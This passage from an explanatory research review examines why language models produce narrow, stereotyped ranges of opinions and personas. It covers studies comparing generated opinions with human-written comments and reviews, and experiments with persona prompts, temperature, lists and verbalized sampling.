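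This is good evidence that ratings and typicality are correlated, but weaker evidence about opinions. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and a base model may give clear prose a higher probability. Part of α could therefore reflect merit rather than bias. One of the four additional datasets also used GPT-4's ratings, which don't measure how people judge text.

The estimates can't go directly into the formula, either, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale corresponds to about 0.003 on the whole-answer scale. With β = 0.1, γ would then be about 1.03 and have almost no effect. With β = 0.001, it would be nearly 4.

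Typicality bias applies to wording, and a rare opinion can be expressed in familiar prose. A rater who likes predictable sentences might be happy with "ban cars at weekends only, because families need somewhere safe to walk". The bias therefore narrows the range of viewpoints only to the extent that unusual views are also worded unusually, and the HelpSteer test doesn't measure that.

Some direct evidence suggests that variety disappears at the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety, but direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, reduced it. After tuning, all the answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test. However, TruthfulQA's questions are mostly about common misconceptions, and a model that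 answers a factual question consistently may just be right.

### Asking many times and asking for a list

When a user repeats a request for one opinion in a new conversation, the model has no record of its earlier answer, so each answer is a fresh draw from the same narrowed probabilities. If the first view has an 83% share, about 17 of 20 answers will express it. The effect also appears outside opinions. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday.

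Raising the temperature can only partly undo this. Temperature divides the differences between the model's log-probabilities, so a setting of 2 would exactly reverse a γ of 2 in a simple choice among four options. But *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that when every option should have been equally likely, over 94% of calls gave the same one. For some prompts the gap in log-probability exceeded 14 (natural log), or odds of more than a million to one, which a temperature of 2 would reduce only to about 1,100 to 1.

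A list works differently because the model generates each opinion with the earlier ones in its context. Repeating the first view would be a poor continuation of a list of different opinions, so the second view becomes likely, then the third. The drawback is that each view gets one entry, however common or rare it is.

Zhang and colleagues prove this under the assumption that the tuned model is fully collapsed, meaning that it has one fixed reply to any given prompt. A request for one opinion then always returns the reference model's most common answer. A request for a list always returns the same list, and picking from it at random gives each entry an equal chance. In the four-view example, these equal shares have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the reference model's shares, compared with 0.6 for repeated requests for one opinion, which always return the first view. So the list does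 better even on prevalence, which it isn't designed to measure.

If a collapsed model always returns the same ten viewpoints, asking it a hundred times adds no new ones, even if the model could describe many others. Real models vary more than this, but the assumption suggests that changing the request should find more new views than repeating it.

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. Their proof shows that such a reply can reproduce the reference model's shares if its probabilities are correct. It doesn't show that a model will write the correct probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues expect some error. The probabilities should help estimate how common each answer is rather than produce a wider range of answers. This fits the finding in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) that verbalized sampling covers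 about as many different answers as simply asking for all of them.

Even if the reference model's shares were recovered perfectly, they would not be equivalent to a poll, because they come from text, and people who write about car bans are not a random sample of residents. If campaigners wrote most of the articles, the model would assign most of the probability to their views before any tuning.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the training instead. Their method raises the reward of each good but rare answer until it is as probable as a common one. With β = 0.1, the fourth view would get a bonus of 0.14 over the first, the same amount that made the two equally probable in the example above. Each of the four views would then appear in 25% of separate requests. This would improve coverage, but the views would have equal shares, as they do in a list.

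### Why a view attracts the most telling person

Once the model has a viewpoint, it has to find someone to hold it. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain how people go wrong when they think about groups. They build on the representativeness heuristic, an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A trait *t* is representative of a group *G* if it is much more common in that group than in a comparison group:

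representativeness = Pr(*t* given *G*) ÷ Pr(*t* given the comparison group)

People think first of the traits whose frequency in a group is highest relative to their frequency elsewhere, and they overestimate how common those traits are. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, but that is the age bracket in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States, so people picture Floridians as old. About 10% of Irish people have red hair, which is far from typical but well above the share elsewhere. These stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth" because they exaggerate a real difference between groups.

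To see how this would affect the car-ban personas, suppose a city has 1,000 residents, 100 of whom cycle to work. If 10% of the cyclists and 5% of the other residents want to ban even delivery vans, then 10 cyclists and 45 others hold the view, so about 82% of the people who hold it do not cycle to work. Cycling to work is still the most telling detail about someone who holds the view, because the view is twice as common among cyclists as among other residents.

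A model that chose at random among the people who hold the opinion would describe a cyclist 18% of the time. That rate would be 0% if it always chose the most probable group and 100% if it always chose the most telling label. The task encourages the telling label because a persona is supposed to make a viewpoint understandable, and "cycles to work" explains a wish to ban vans much better than "takes the bus" does. In the opening example, Maya wants an outright ban and cycles to work.

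Applying the account this way stretches it. Bordalo and colleagues study the opposite question, in which people know the group and judge how common a trait is, so their theory applies most directly to persona-first generation, where the model starts with a persona, such as a cyclist, and has to supply an opinion. They also warn against treating stereotyping as simply confusing the share of a group that has a trait with the share of people with the trait who belong to the group. Most red-haired people are not Irish, because Ireland is small, so someone who confused the two would underestimate how common red hair is among the Irish.

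In one version of the theory, people multiply each trait's true share by its representativeness raised to a power θ, then rescale the results to sum to 1. With θ = 0, they judge correctly. With θ = 1, the cyclists' 10% support for banning vans becomes 0.10 × 2, or 0.20, while the 90% who don't support it become 0.90 × (0.90/0.95), or 0.85. After rescaling, people imagine that 19% of cyclists support the ban, nearly double the real figure.

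Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea by showing 301 people 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 cartoon boys. When the boys wore the same mix of colours, 35% of participants named the less common colour as the most common one. When the researchers changed only the boys' green shirts to blue, giving each group a colour of its own, 46% made this mistake. The effect appeared in five of the six samples that used this kind of design, but in only three of the five that used groups with ordered traits.

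If language models behave similarly, a persona should depend on who else is on the list. A bus driver might worry about road space when listed with a cyclist, but about wages when listed with a shopkeeper. The opposing pairs that Dong and colleagues request would then strengthen the stereotypes, since each person is the other's comparison group. Researchers could check this by generating the same persona alongside different people.

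Bordalo and colleagues also compared what Americans believe about liberals and conservatives with what members of those groups say about themselves. Across 111 comparisons, the believed gap was larger than the real one in 109. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, repeated this test with six language models. They asked each model to place the Democratic and Republican parties on numbered scales, mostly from 1 to 7, for ten political issues. They then estimated a factor *g* from

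believed average = own average + *g* × (own average − other party's average)

The average *g* was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, compared with 0.44 for human respondents. Suppose Democrats really average 3 on some issue and Republicans 5. If *g* is the same for both parties, the human average moves these positions to about 2.1 and 5.9, and GPT-4's moves them to about 1.2 and 6.8.

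The estimates vary a lot from issue to issue. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, Llama 3 8B, a small model, shrank the differences on average. When Jeoung and colleagues tested whether the most representative answers drove the errors, the results were less consistent. For example, GPT-4's coefficient for Republicans on the ten issues was about zero. The evidence for the exaggeration is therefore stronger than the evidence for its proposed cause. All six models are also old, and placing a party on a scale is a different task from inventing a person.

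Stereotypes in a language model also require a different explanation, because the mechanism that Bordalo and colleagues describe relies on what comes to a person's mind. The simplest possibility is that models learn the stereotypes from text by people who exaggerate, or who mention a trait mainly when it is distinctive. In that case the stereotypes would be present in the reference model, before raters had scored anything.

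### How a small difference between groups becomes a total one

A model can also exaggerate group differences without any bias towards distinctive traits. For example, suppose 60% of one group support the car ban and 40% oppose it, while the shares are reversed in a second group of equal size. If a researcher asks for one persona per group and the model gives each persona its group's most common opinion, one persona will support the ban and the other will oppose it.

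| | First group's support | Second group's support | Gap | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| One persona per group | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |

The gap between the two groups is five times as large among the personas as among the real people, but overall support is exactly right because the 40-point errors in the two groups cancel out. A researcher who checks only the total against a poll will therefore find a perfect match. Group membership accounts for 4% of the variation in opinion among the real people and all of it among the personas.

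Each persona is reasonable on its own, because a member of the first group is more likely than not to support the ban. The problem is using the most likely opinion to represent everyone. Generating a hundred personas per group wouldn't help if the model chose the most likely opinion each time. Five per group would be enough if three in the first group and two in the second supported the ban.

To catch the error, a check has to compare opinions within each group, which requires survey data with enough respondents in each one. The errors cancel here because the numbers are symmetrical. With groups of unequal size, as in the raking example, the total would be wrong too.

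### Which explanation is right?

Narrowing and representativeness can produce the same exaggerated gap between two groups. If preference tuning narrows opinion within each group with γ = 3, the first group's 60% support becomes 0.6³ ÷ (0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%, and the second group's 40% becomes 23%. Representativeness with θ = 1 also gives 77% and 23%. A researcher who finds a gap of 54 points instead of 20 can't tell from the gap alone which mechanism caused it.

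The two explanations make different predictions about views that are distinctive of a group but rare within it, such as support among cyclists for banning delivery vans. Real support among cyclists was 10%. Representativeness with θ = 1 raises it to 19%, whereas narrowing with γ = 3 cuts it to about 0.1%. Representativeness is the better explanation if generated cyclists express the view too often, and narrowing is better if they almost never do. Both could operate in one system, for example if the model drops most rare views from its list of opinions and then assigns each remaining view to people with the traits most distinctive of those who hold it.

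Testing this requires a survey that records opinions by group, and versions of the same model from before and after preference tuning. If the exaggeration is present before tuning, the training text is the likely source, and changing how raters score answers would do little to remove it.

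## Comparisons of generated opinions with opinions people wrote

Theory predicts that a model's list of opinions will be narrower than the range people hold, but it doesn't predict how much narrower. To measure the difference, researchers collect what people have written on a question, have a model generate opinions on the same question, and compare the two.

### Precision and recall

Validity, or precision, is the share of the model's points that at least one person also made. Coverage, or recall, is the share of people's points that the model also made.

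Suppose residents' letters to the council about the car ban contain 20 distinct points. A model lists 10 points, and six of them match points in the letters, so precision is 6/10, or 60%. But two of the six match the same point, that exhaust fumes harm people who live in the centre. The list therefore covers only five of the residents' 20 points, and recall is 5/20, or 25%.

Precision and recall both depend on how much the model and the people wrote. If the model lists 40 points and 24 of them match, precision is still 60%, but recall might rise to 14/20, or 70%, simply because the list is longer. If another thousand letters arrive, some of the model's unmatched points will probably find a match, which raises precision, but the letters will also contain points the model missed, which lowers recall.

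### GPT-4 against crowd workers

Hayati and colleagues made an early comparison in work from 2023, revised in 2024. They counted criteria clusters, the groups of similar values behind the opinions, and compared the totals for GPT-4 and for people, without matching individual opinions.

They first used four collections of texts to look for GPT-4's saturation point, where it stops producing new criteria. The first, Social-Chem-101, contains everyday norms, such as "It's good to be a hard worker". The second has 67 claims from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to argue with them. The third contains possible hate speech for the model to label, and the fourth contains short stories for it to continue.

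When GPT-4 wrote 20 opinions on a norm, the median number of clusters of criteria was eight for agreeing and seven for disagreeing. The medians were seven for each side on the Change My View claims, and only four and five for hate speech. GPT-4 often gave two or three criteria per opinion, so ten opinions on one side could have produced more than twenty clusters. Many of the criteria were therefore repeated.

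Hayati and colleagues concede that some of their curves may not have levelled off by 20 opinions, where the experiment stopped. Some statements reached 17 clusters on one side. Seven or eight clusters is therefore typical for GPT-4 in a list of 20 opinions, but may not be the most it can produce.

To collect human opinions, the researchers hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Three workers wrote about each statement. Each had to give at least three reasons for agreeing and three for disagreeing, whatever they believed, and could earn a bonus for giving more. GPT-4 then extracted the criteria from their answers and grouped them the same way it had grouped its own.

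| Statements and stance | Clusters, crowd workers | Clusters, GPT-4 | GPT-4 as a share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms, agree | 9.17 | 8.14 | 89% |
| Social norms, disagree | 10.04 | 7.91 | 79% |
| Change My View, agree | 10.56 | 7.86 | 74% |
| Change My View, disagree | 11.00 | 8.30 | 75% |

Hayati and colleagues summarise this result by calling the model "on par with human", but their numbers support that only if "human" means one or two people. GPT-4 had fewer clusters in all four comparisons, and about a quarter fewer on the Change My View claims. In a separate analysis, one worker usually produced fewer clusters than GPT-4, while two or more together tended to match or exceed it. The human figures in the table must therefore pool the workers who wrote about each statement.

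Matching a pair of crowd workers is impressive for a model that costs very little to run, but it is a weak test of a list meant to represent the opinions of a city. A fourth or fortieth resident could well give a reason the first three didn't think of, though the experiment had no larger groups to test this.

Equal counts also wouldn't mean equal content, because GPT-4 could produce eight clusters and three residents together could produce eight different ones. The closest thing to a test of overlap is a comparison of the criteria words, in which GPT-4's words matched people's 46% of the time for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones. Llama 3 and Mixtral, two models with downloadable weights, scored 30% or less. Even GPT-4's figures may be too high, because GPT-4 also chose the words that summarised the human opinions and may have tended to use the same words for both.

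Arguments against a norm most often appealed to personal growth when people wrote them, and to freedom and autonomy when the models generated them.

The human opinions also have problems. One worker was asked for reasons to agree and disagree with the claim that a child's struggles at school are nearly always the parents' fault. All the printed reasons, including those listed under "agree", argue against the claim. They are also laid out as points with headings, much as a chatbot would write them, although the instructions banned chatbots. One example proves little, but errors like this could make the workers look more or less varied than they were.

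### Matching claims about US regulations

A much larger study, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), compares models with people who had a stake in the question. When a US federal agency wants to make a regulation, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. The study collected 42.3 million of these comments, covering 44 agencies and the years 2016 to 2026. The comparison used 558 rulemakings, which had drawn 43,371 distinct claims.

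Each model received the provisions of a proposed rule and had to list the claims members of the public were likely to submit. This task resembles the first half of opinion-first generation.

Spangher and colleagues matched the claims in four steps:

1. A program grouped near-identical comments, so that a letter-writing campaign counted once.
2. A language model split each remaining comment into separate claims.
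3. For every claim that a tested model had generated, a search using embedding vectors found up to three of the closest human claims about the same rule.
4. GPT-4o-mini labelled each pair as "same", "related", "different" or "opposing".

Only "same" counts as a match. If a generated opinion is that 30 days is too short a deadline for small manufacturers, a comment that small firms need longer than 30 days is "same". A comment that small firms need help with the cost is "related", and a comment that 30 days is too generous is "opposing". A person who checked 52 pairs without seeing GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with it on 86.5% of them.

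The table shows results for a plain request and for a version in which the model wrote separately as seven kinds of commenter, including a labour union, a company and an ordinary citizen. The researchers pooled the seven lists before scoring them.

| Model | Precision, plain | Recall, plain | Precision, personas | Recall, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | 27.0% | 21.0% | 53.8% |
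| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | 40.4% | 19.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% | 20.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 32.5% | 45.6% |

A fifth model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, had a precision of 22.1% and a recall of 35.1% with the plain request. So roughly seven or eight in ten of the models' claims matched nothing that commenters had submitted, and the models missed about 60 to 73% of what commenters submitted. GPT-5, the most capable of the five, had the lowest precision. All five are now well behind the best models, but this result gives little reason to assume that a more capable model would do better.

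Most of the large gain in recall from personas comes from length. Four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims with personas, and their precision hardly changed, as in the example of the longer list about the car ban. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote about half as many claims with personas, but its recall still rose by 12 points, so length can't explain the whole gain.

The matching method also limits recall. Each generated claim can match at most three human ones, so a list of 46 claims, the median for GPT-5-mini, can cover no more than 138. GPT-5-mini wrote lists of similar length almost regardless of how many claims a rule had attracted. This limit may partly explain low recall for the most contentious rules.

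Low precision is hard to interpret. Between 55 and 63% of the generated claims were on a subject that commenters had raised but made a point that none of them had made, and some of these may be sensible objections that nobody happened to submit. People also make points that nobody else makes, so a fair baseline would be how often one commenter's claims match those of the others. Spangher and colleagues give a human baseline for which side claims take, but not for precision.

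The generated claims differed in kind from the claims people wrote. Of GPT-5-mini's claims, 86% were requests to modify a provision, compared with 44% of human claims, and 5% were outright opposition to a provision, compared with 30%. Three-fifths of its arguments were procedural, for example that a provision was unclear, compared with 16% of people's. Appeals to values made up 27% of human claims and under 5% of GPT-5-mini's. Personal experience, which appeared in human claims, was almost absent from the generated ones.

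A list like this about the car ban would contain many requests to define "delivery vehicle" more clearly and very few objections from people who simply think the ban is wrong. But the effect may be weaker for a question in ordinary language. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the legal wording of a proposed rule leads a model to write more like lawyers and officials, but they did not test this.

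They also gave GPT-5 facts and citations taken from comments on other rules. Precision rose from 18.1 to 24.7%, which they take as a sign that models lack information rather than instructions. But recall fell from 37.8 to 28.6%, so the added information seems to have made the list more accurate but less complete.

### Which groups the models represented

Spangher and colleagues sorted commenters into groups and compared how often the models agreed with each group. They counted only pairs in which the model and the commenter had both taken a position on the same point, which were labelled "same" or "opposing", and calculated the share labelled "same".

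Four of the five models agreed least with labour unions when given the plain request. GPT-4o-mini agreed 68% of the time with government bodies that had commented and 38% of the time with unions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 47% and 26%. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, which agreed 68% of the time with industry and 61% with unions.

These percentages do not measure coverage. When the researchers measured coverage for each group, they found almost no imbalance. Averaged over ten runs, each group's share of the matched claims was between 0.97 and 1.04 times what a random draw from the same rule's commenters would give. The method could miss a bias of a few percent but not a large one. Their conclusion that models rarely make the points of unions, advocates or individuals is misleading because the models missed most of every group's points.

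Other commenters disagree with unions too, which partly explains the models' low agreement with them. Within the same rulemaking, randomly chosen commenters agreed with one another 75% of the time and with unions 67% of the time, though the second figure rests on only six pairs. Human claims from other rulemakings at the same agency agreed with unions 14% of the time and with other groups 23 to 36% of the time. Spangher and colleagues conclude from these baselines that the models side with the median commenter, and that the median commenter does not share the unions' demands on safety.

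Siding with the median is still a fault when the task is to list viewpoints. Suppose a taxi drivers' union wants an exemption from the car ban and most other residents oppose one. If a model mentions taxis only to argue against an exemption, it has covered the topic but missed the union's viewpoint.

The size of the gap is uncertain because "opposing" was the least reliable label. When four other models reviewed a sample of the pairs GPT-4o-mini had labelled "opposing", they confirmed the label for only 18 to 33% of them. Two other models that relabelled all the pairs still found the lowest agreement with unions.

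### How points combine in one text

A model can mention everything that people mention and still produce texts that all sound alike. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) tested for this with reviews of 100 books from the website Goodreads. The human reviews all date from 2017 or earlier, so no chatbot could have written them.

They split each human review into sentences and grouped sentences with similar embedding vectors. Each group is an aspect, such as complaints about a slow ending. They described each review by the share of its sentences in each aspect. A review with six sentences about the ending and four about the prose is described as 60% ending and 40% prose. They then sorted each book's reviews into five clusters with similar descriptions, which they call perspectives.

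The test measured how many of the aspects and perspectives in 1,000 human reviews of each book appeared at least once in a set of generated reviews. In the persona version, the model wrote each review as a different person from Ge and colleagues' collection.

| Model | Aspects covered, plain | Aspects covered, personas | Perspectives covered, plain | Perspectives covered, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
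| GPT-4.1 mini | 41% | 66% | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72% | 98% | 29% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 92% | 32% | 38% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 73% | 76% | 43% | 40% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 69% | 38% | 44% |

Human reviews the researchers had held back covered 97.6% of the perspectives. Personas therefore almost closed the gap in aspects for Gemini 2.5 but left a very large gap in perspectives for every model. Majer and colleagues conclude that persona prompting can bridge the gap, but this is true at most for aspects. Elsewhere in the paper they call the variety of aspects "merely performative", which fits their data better.

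Gemini 2.5 had the highest coverage of aspects with personas and the lowest coverage of perspectives, probably because each of its reviews touched on a bit of everything. Similarly, fifty letters about the car ban that each gave a sentence to air quality, shops, disabled access and cost would cover every topic but would all be the same kind of letter. A real resident might instead write a whole page about the loading bay outside their shop.

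The rare aspects that did appear took up too little of the generated text. The coverage figures don't show this, because an aspect counts as covered even if it appears in only one sentence.

However, the perspectives are a rough measure. The researchers chose five per book, and the clusters reflect what reviewers discuss more than what they think of it. One aspect included reviews by a reader who couldn't see why the book was on so many "top read" lists and another who urged people to read it before they die. A model could therefore get credit for an aspect while expressing only the favourable opinion.

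Human reviewers gave an average of 3.52 stars out of five. GPT-4.1 mini gave an average of 4.07 with the plain request and 3.48 with personas, so personas brought the model's average very close to the human one. But the ratings generated with personas varied much less than the human ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.70 compared with 1.30.

Taste in novels is also not quite a contested question, and a book review doesn't decide anything that people have to live with. The models were probably trained on many such reviews. Majer and colleagues estimate that one large collection of web text, used to train the OLMo models, contains about 150,000 reviews from Goodreads. If a model trained on that many real reviews still generates such similar ones, the problem is probably in what it generates rather than in its training data.

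### Who wrote the human opinions

These studies measure recall against what particular sets of writers said, and none of the three sets is a sample of the public. Of the 60 crowd workers who wrote about social norms for Hayati and colleagues, 47 were White and 45 had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They had to invent arguments for both sides, so their answers show which reasons people can think of, not which ones they hold.

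People who comment on federal regulations choose to do so, and Spangher and colleagues classify about 30% of the comments as the work of specialists. If a model listed a view that is widespread among people who never comment but missing from the comments, it would count as a false point. The comparison could also make models look more accurate than they are, because if they learned mostly from people who write a lot, their lists may match commenters' views better than other people's.

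The matches also cannot show how common a view is. Grouping near-identical comments makes sense for measuring coverage, but it gives one campaign of about 98,000 submissions on a review of national monuments the same weight as a single letter.

A match also doesn't show whether the model's persona resembles the people who hold the viewpoint. Suppose a model writes that the centre should stay open to cars because the shops depend on drivers, and assigns this view to Frank, the shop owner. The viewpoint counts as a perfect match even if the only resident who made the point was a nurse who drives in to shop after night shifts.

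Spangher and colleagues tested whether a model writing as a particular group, such as a union, was especially likely to reproduce claims that group had submitted. Matches with the persona's own group occurred 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as expected by chance, and matches with other groups 1.03 to 1.07 times as often. The persona did change the model's position, though not always in the expected direction. GPT-5 agreed with unions 76% of the time when writing as a government agency and 51% when writing as an ordinary citizen.

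## Experiments that vary the prompt to widen the range of opinions

Personas raised coverage in the comparisons with human writing, but most of the lists also got longer. Separating the effect of personas from that of length requires changing one part of the prompt at a time. Yao did this with 100 questions that people had asked a chatbot, such as why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women. Seven models from seven companies answered them, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

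### Five levels of detail and three kinds of conversation

Yao described the same 20 invented Americans at four lengths. The shortest description gives only an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher." The next identifies the teacher as Sarah Johnson, a 34-year-old Black woman in Atlanta. A version of about 60 words adds education, income, marital status, religion and politics, and the longest adds a life story of about 150 words. The models also answered without any persona, for a total of five levels of detail.

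Yao combined each level with three kinds of conversation. In the simplest, each persona answers the question once. In the interview, each persona answers the question and then answers the follow-up "What else do you think about this topic?" twice. In the group discussion, five personas talk for three rounds, and each can read what the others have written.

Another model then split every answer into single-sentence opinions. It left out facts, practical advice and remarks such as "I agree with Sarah", which would otherwise make discussions look different from interviews. Yao checked 398 of these opinions by hand and accepted 98%.

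### Distance and unmatched clusters

The main measure is mean pairwise distance, the average embedding distance over all pairs of opinions. For *N* opinions with vectors *x*₁ to *x*_N, it is

MPD = 2/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(*x*_i, *x*_j))

where the sum runs over every pair and cos is the similarity of the two vectors. If three opinions on the car ban have similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, their distances are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, and the mean is 0.53. Adding more opinions of the same kind doesn't raise the score, so it can compare lists of different lengths.

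But a set of opinions with fewer viewpoints can score higher. Suppose ten opinions express two viewpoints, five opinions each, with a distance of 0.1 between opinions that share a viewpoint and 0.9 between those that don't. Their score, the mean distance between pairs, is 0.54. Ten opinions with ten different viewpoints, all 0.5 apart, score 0.50.

Yao therefore also grouped opinions with similar meanings into clusters. These clusters are very narrow. Depending on the model, twenty answers without a persona contained 75 to 141 clusters per question, whereas Hayati and colleagues typically found seven or eight groups of criteria on each side of a question.

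The unique cluster ratio is the share of clusters in one set of opinions that have no close match in another set. If interviews about the car ban produce ten clusters and eight have no close match in the group discussions, the ratio is 80%. Some mismatch is noise. When Yao randomly split one set of answers in half, 29% of the clusters in one half had no match in the other.

### What an occupation adds, and what further detail adds

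The table gives the mean pairwise distance, averaged over the six models that completed every condition.

| Persona | Single answer | Interview | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Occupation only | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.709 |
| With name, age, race, gender and place | 0.664 | 0.709 | 0.697 |
| With education, income, religion and politics | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.696 |
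| With a life story | 0.684 | 0.730 | 0.717 |

In the single-answer column, a single sentence stating an occupation provides 78% of the total gain. The share varies between models. It was about half for Llama 4 Maverick, while GPT-5.4-mini scored higher with an occupation than with a full life story. GPT-5.4-mini is not in the table because it ran only some conditions.

Adding a name, age, race, gender and place lowered the single-answer score on five of the seven models, significantly so on three in statistical tests, and raised it on the other two. Yao suggests that an occupation leads a model to draw on a wide range of text, while demographic details push it towards a stereotype or force it to be consistent. The experiment can't test this explanation because it added all the demographic details at once.

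An occupation probably works well on contested questions because it often gives a person a stake in the answer. For example, a bus driver has reason to think about routes and a shopkeeper about trade. The same link between jobs and interests can also leave a list with one concern per job.

*Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) reports a similar result for wording. Personas made the vocabulary of generated texts more varied, but fine detail in the personas added little. This is weaker evidence about opinions, since two residents can ask for the same exemption in different words.

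Yao also had 27 annotators compare 42 pairs of answers, one written from an occupation alone and one from the version with demographics, without knowing which was which. They found the occupation answer broader in 38% of judgments, the demographic answer broader in 29%, and no difference in 32%. The difference between 38% and 29% is not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.35), and the two people who judged each pair agreed only 52% of the time. The annotators also tended to find occupation answers broader than answers based on a life story, but that difference wasn't significant either. Mean pairwise distance gives the opposite result on most models.

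The check also measured the breadth of a single answer, but the variety in a synthetic population should come from differences between residents. Mean pairwise distance doesn't isolate those differences because it pools the opinions from all 20 answers, so 20 residents who each give every argument could score the same as 20 who disagree with each other.

### More people or longer descriptions?

Yao advises adding more personas rather than lengthening existing ones. When Yao divided the 20 life-story personas into random groups of five, between 59% and 82% of one group's clusters had no close match in another group.

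That is weak support for using more personas rather than more detailed ones. Groups of five produced only about 41 to 66 opinions per question, so many clusters would go unmatched by chance. Yao also measured how much variety increases when two sets of opinions are merged. On all six models tested, merging two groups of five added slightly less variety than merging the demographic and life-story versions of all 20 people. An appendix describes the two strategies as "on par", which is a fairer reading than the main text's. Extra personas do have a practical advantage, because an occupation takes much less writing than a life story.

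### Follow-up questions, discussions and cheap tricks

Asking the follow-up question "What else do you think about this topic?" twice, with no persona, raised the mean distance from 0.603 to 0.655. That is more than four-fifths of the gain from specifying an occupation, and it requires two extra calls to the model.

Discussions increased distance but reduced the benefit of using different personas. After adjusting for the number of opinions, Yao found that life-story personas raised the number of clusters by 82% in interviews, 46% in single answers and only 15% in discussions. In a discussion of the question about assertive women, the personas came to agree that childhood and the media create the problem and that exposure solves it. In a discussion of the car ban, Arthur and Frank may respond to Maya's point about exhaust fumes instead of mentioning the wheelchair or the shop.

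Telling the personas to disagree didn't increase the distance. In a separate test with one DeepSeek model, this instruction raised the number of opinions in the later rounds from 72 to 120 per question, while the mean distance fell from 0.723 to 0.716. Samples of equal size from the two conditions contained about 57 clusters each, so the list of 120 probably contains more viewpoints in total. Yao's conclusion that generating more opinions doesn't make them more diverse is therefore too strict for someone who wants coverage.

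Yao recommends running both interviews and discussions because, on average, 79% of the clusters from one had no close match in the other. For random halves of the answers written without personas, the figure was 29%, an apparent difference of 50 percentage points. But those answers repeat one another more than answers written with personas, so two runs of the same persona interviews might differ by well over 29%. The benefit of combining formats is uncertain without a comparison of two such runs.

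The cheapest changes did almost nothing:

| Change to the prompt or settings | Average gain in distance |
|---|---|
| Mention that respondents vary in age, race, income and so on | 0.002 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Ask the model to "consider diverse perspectives" | 0.007 |
| Give each answer one of five personalities, such as "analytical, cautious" | 0.025 |
| Give each answer an occupation | 0.064 |

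*The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, matches the temperature result: answers to open-ended requests remained similar even at high temperatures. The paper attributes part of this similarity to the fixed formatting that surrounds each message to a chatbot.

Yao's "diverse perspectives" prompt asked for one answer that takes different perspectives into account, and a chatbot can do that by writing the same balanced summary 20 times. None of the 19 main conditions asked for a list of opinions from different people, so the result for this prompt doesn't count against opinion-first generation.

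### Asking for a list with probabilities

Verbalized sampling asks for a list by adding a sentence to the request, which VentureBeat quotes as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." Zhang and colleagues found that in creative writing, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. They also report improvements in simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and synthetic data, without a loss of factual accuracy or safety.

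Part of this gain may come from asking for a list rather than for probabilities, since a direct request yields only one response at a time. An appendix to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compares lists with and without probabilities. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the answers when it could list up to 50, and 84.3% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, at 89.8% compared with 88.6% without them.

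Neither result is about contested questions. Two poems can differ in their rhymes without expressing different opinions, and a list of simple answers draws on a known, finite set.

### How alike the answers of different models are

A researcher could also put the same question to several companies' models and combine the answers. This helps only if the models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 responses from each model to each request. It measured how similar whole responses were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

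Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, had an average similarity of 0.81. Both began a description of a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our". By this measure, asking a second model can add only slightly more variety than asking the first model again.

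These similarity scores need a baseline, however. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests, but note that this is only a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a more useful baseline from the same models' responses by comparing pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The least similar pairs of models therefore scored about the same as pairs of responses with different ideas, and high scores partly reflect the responses' shared subject and format.

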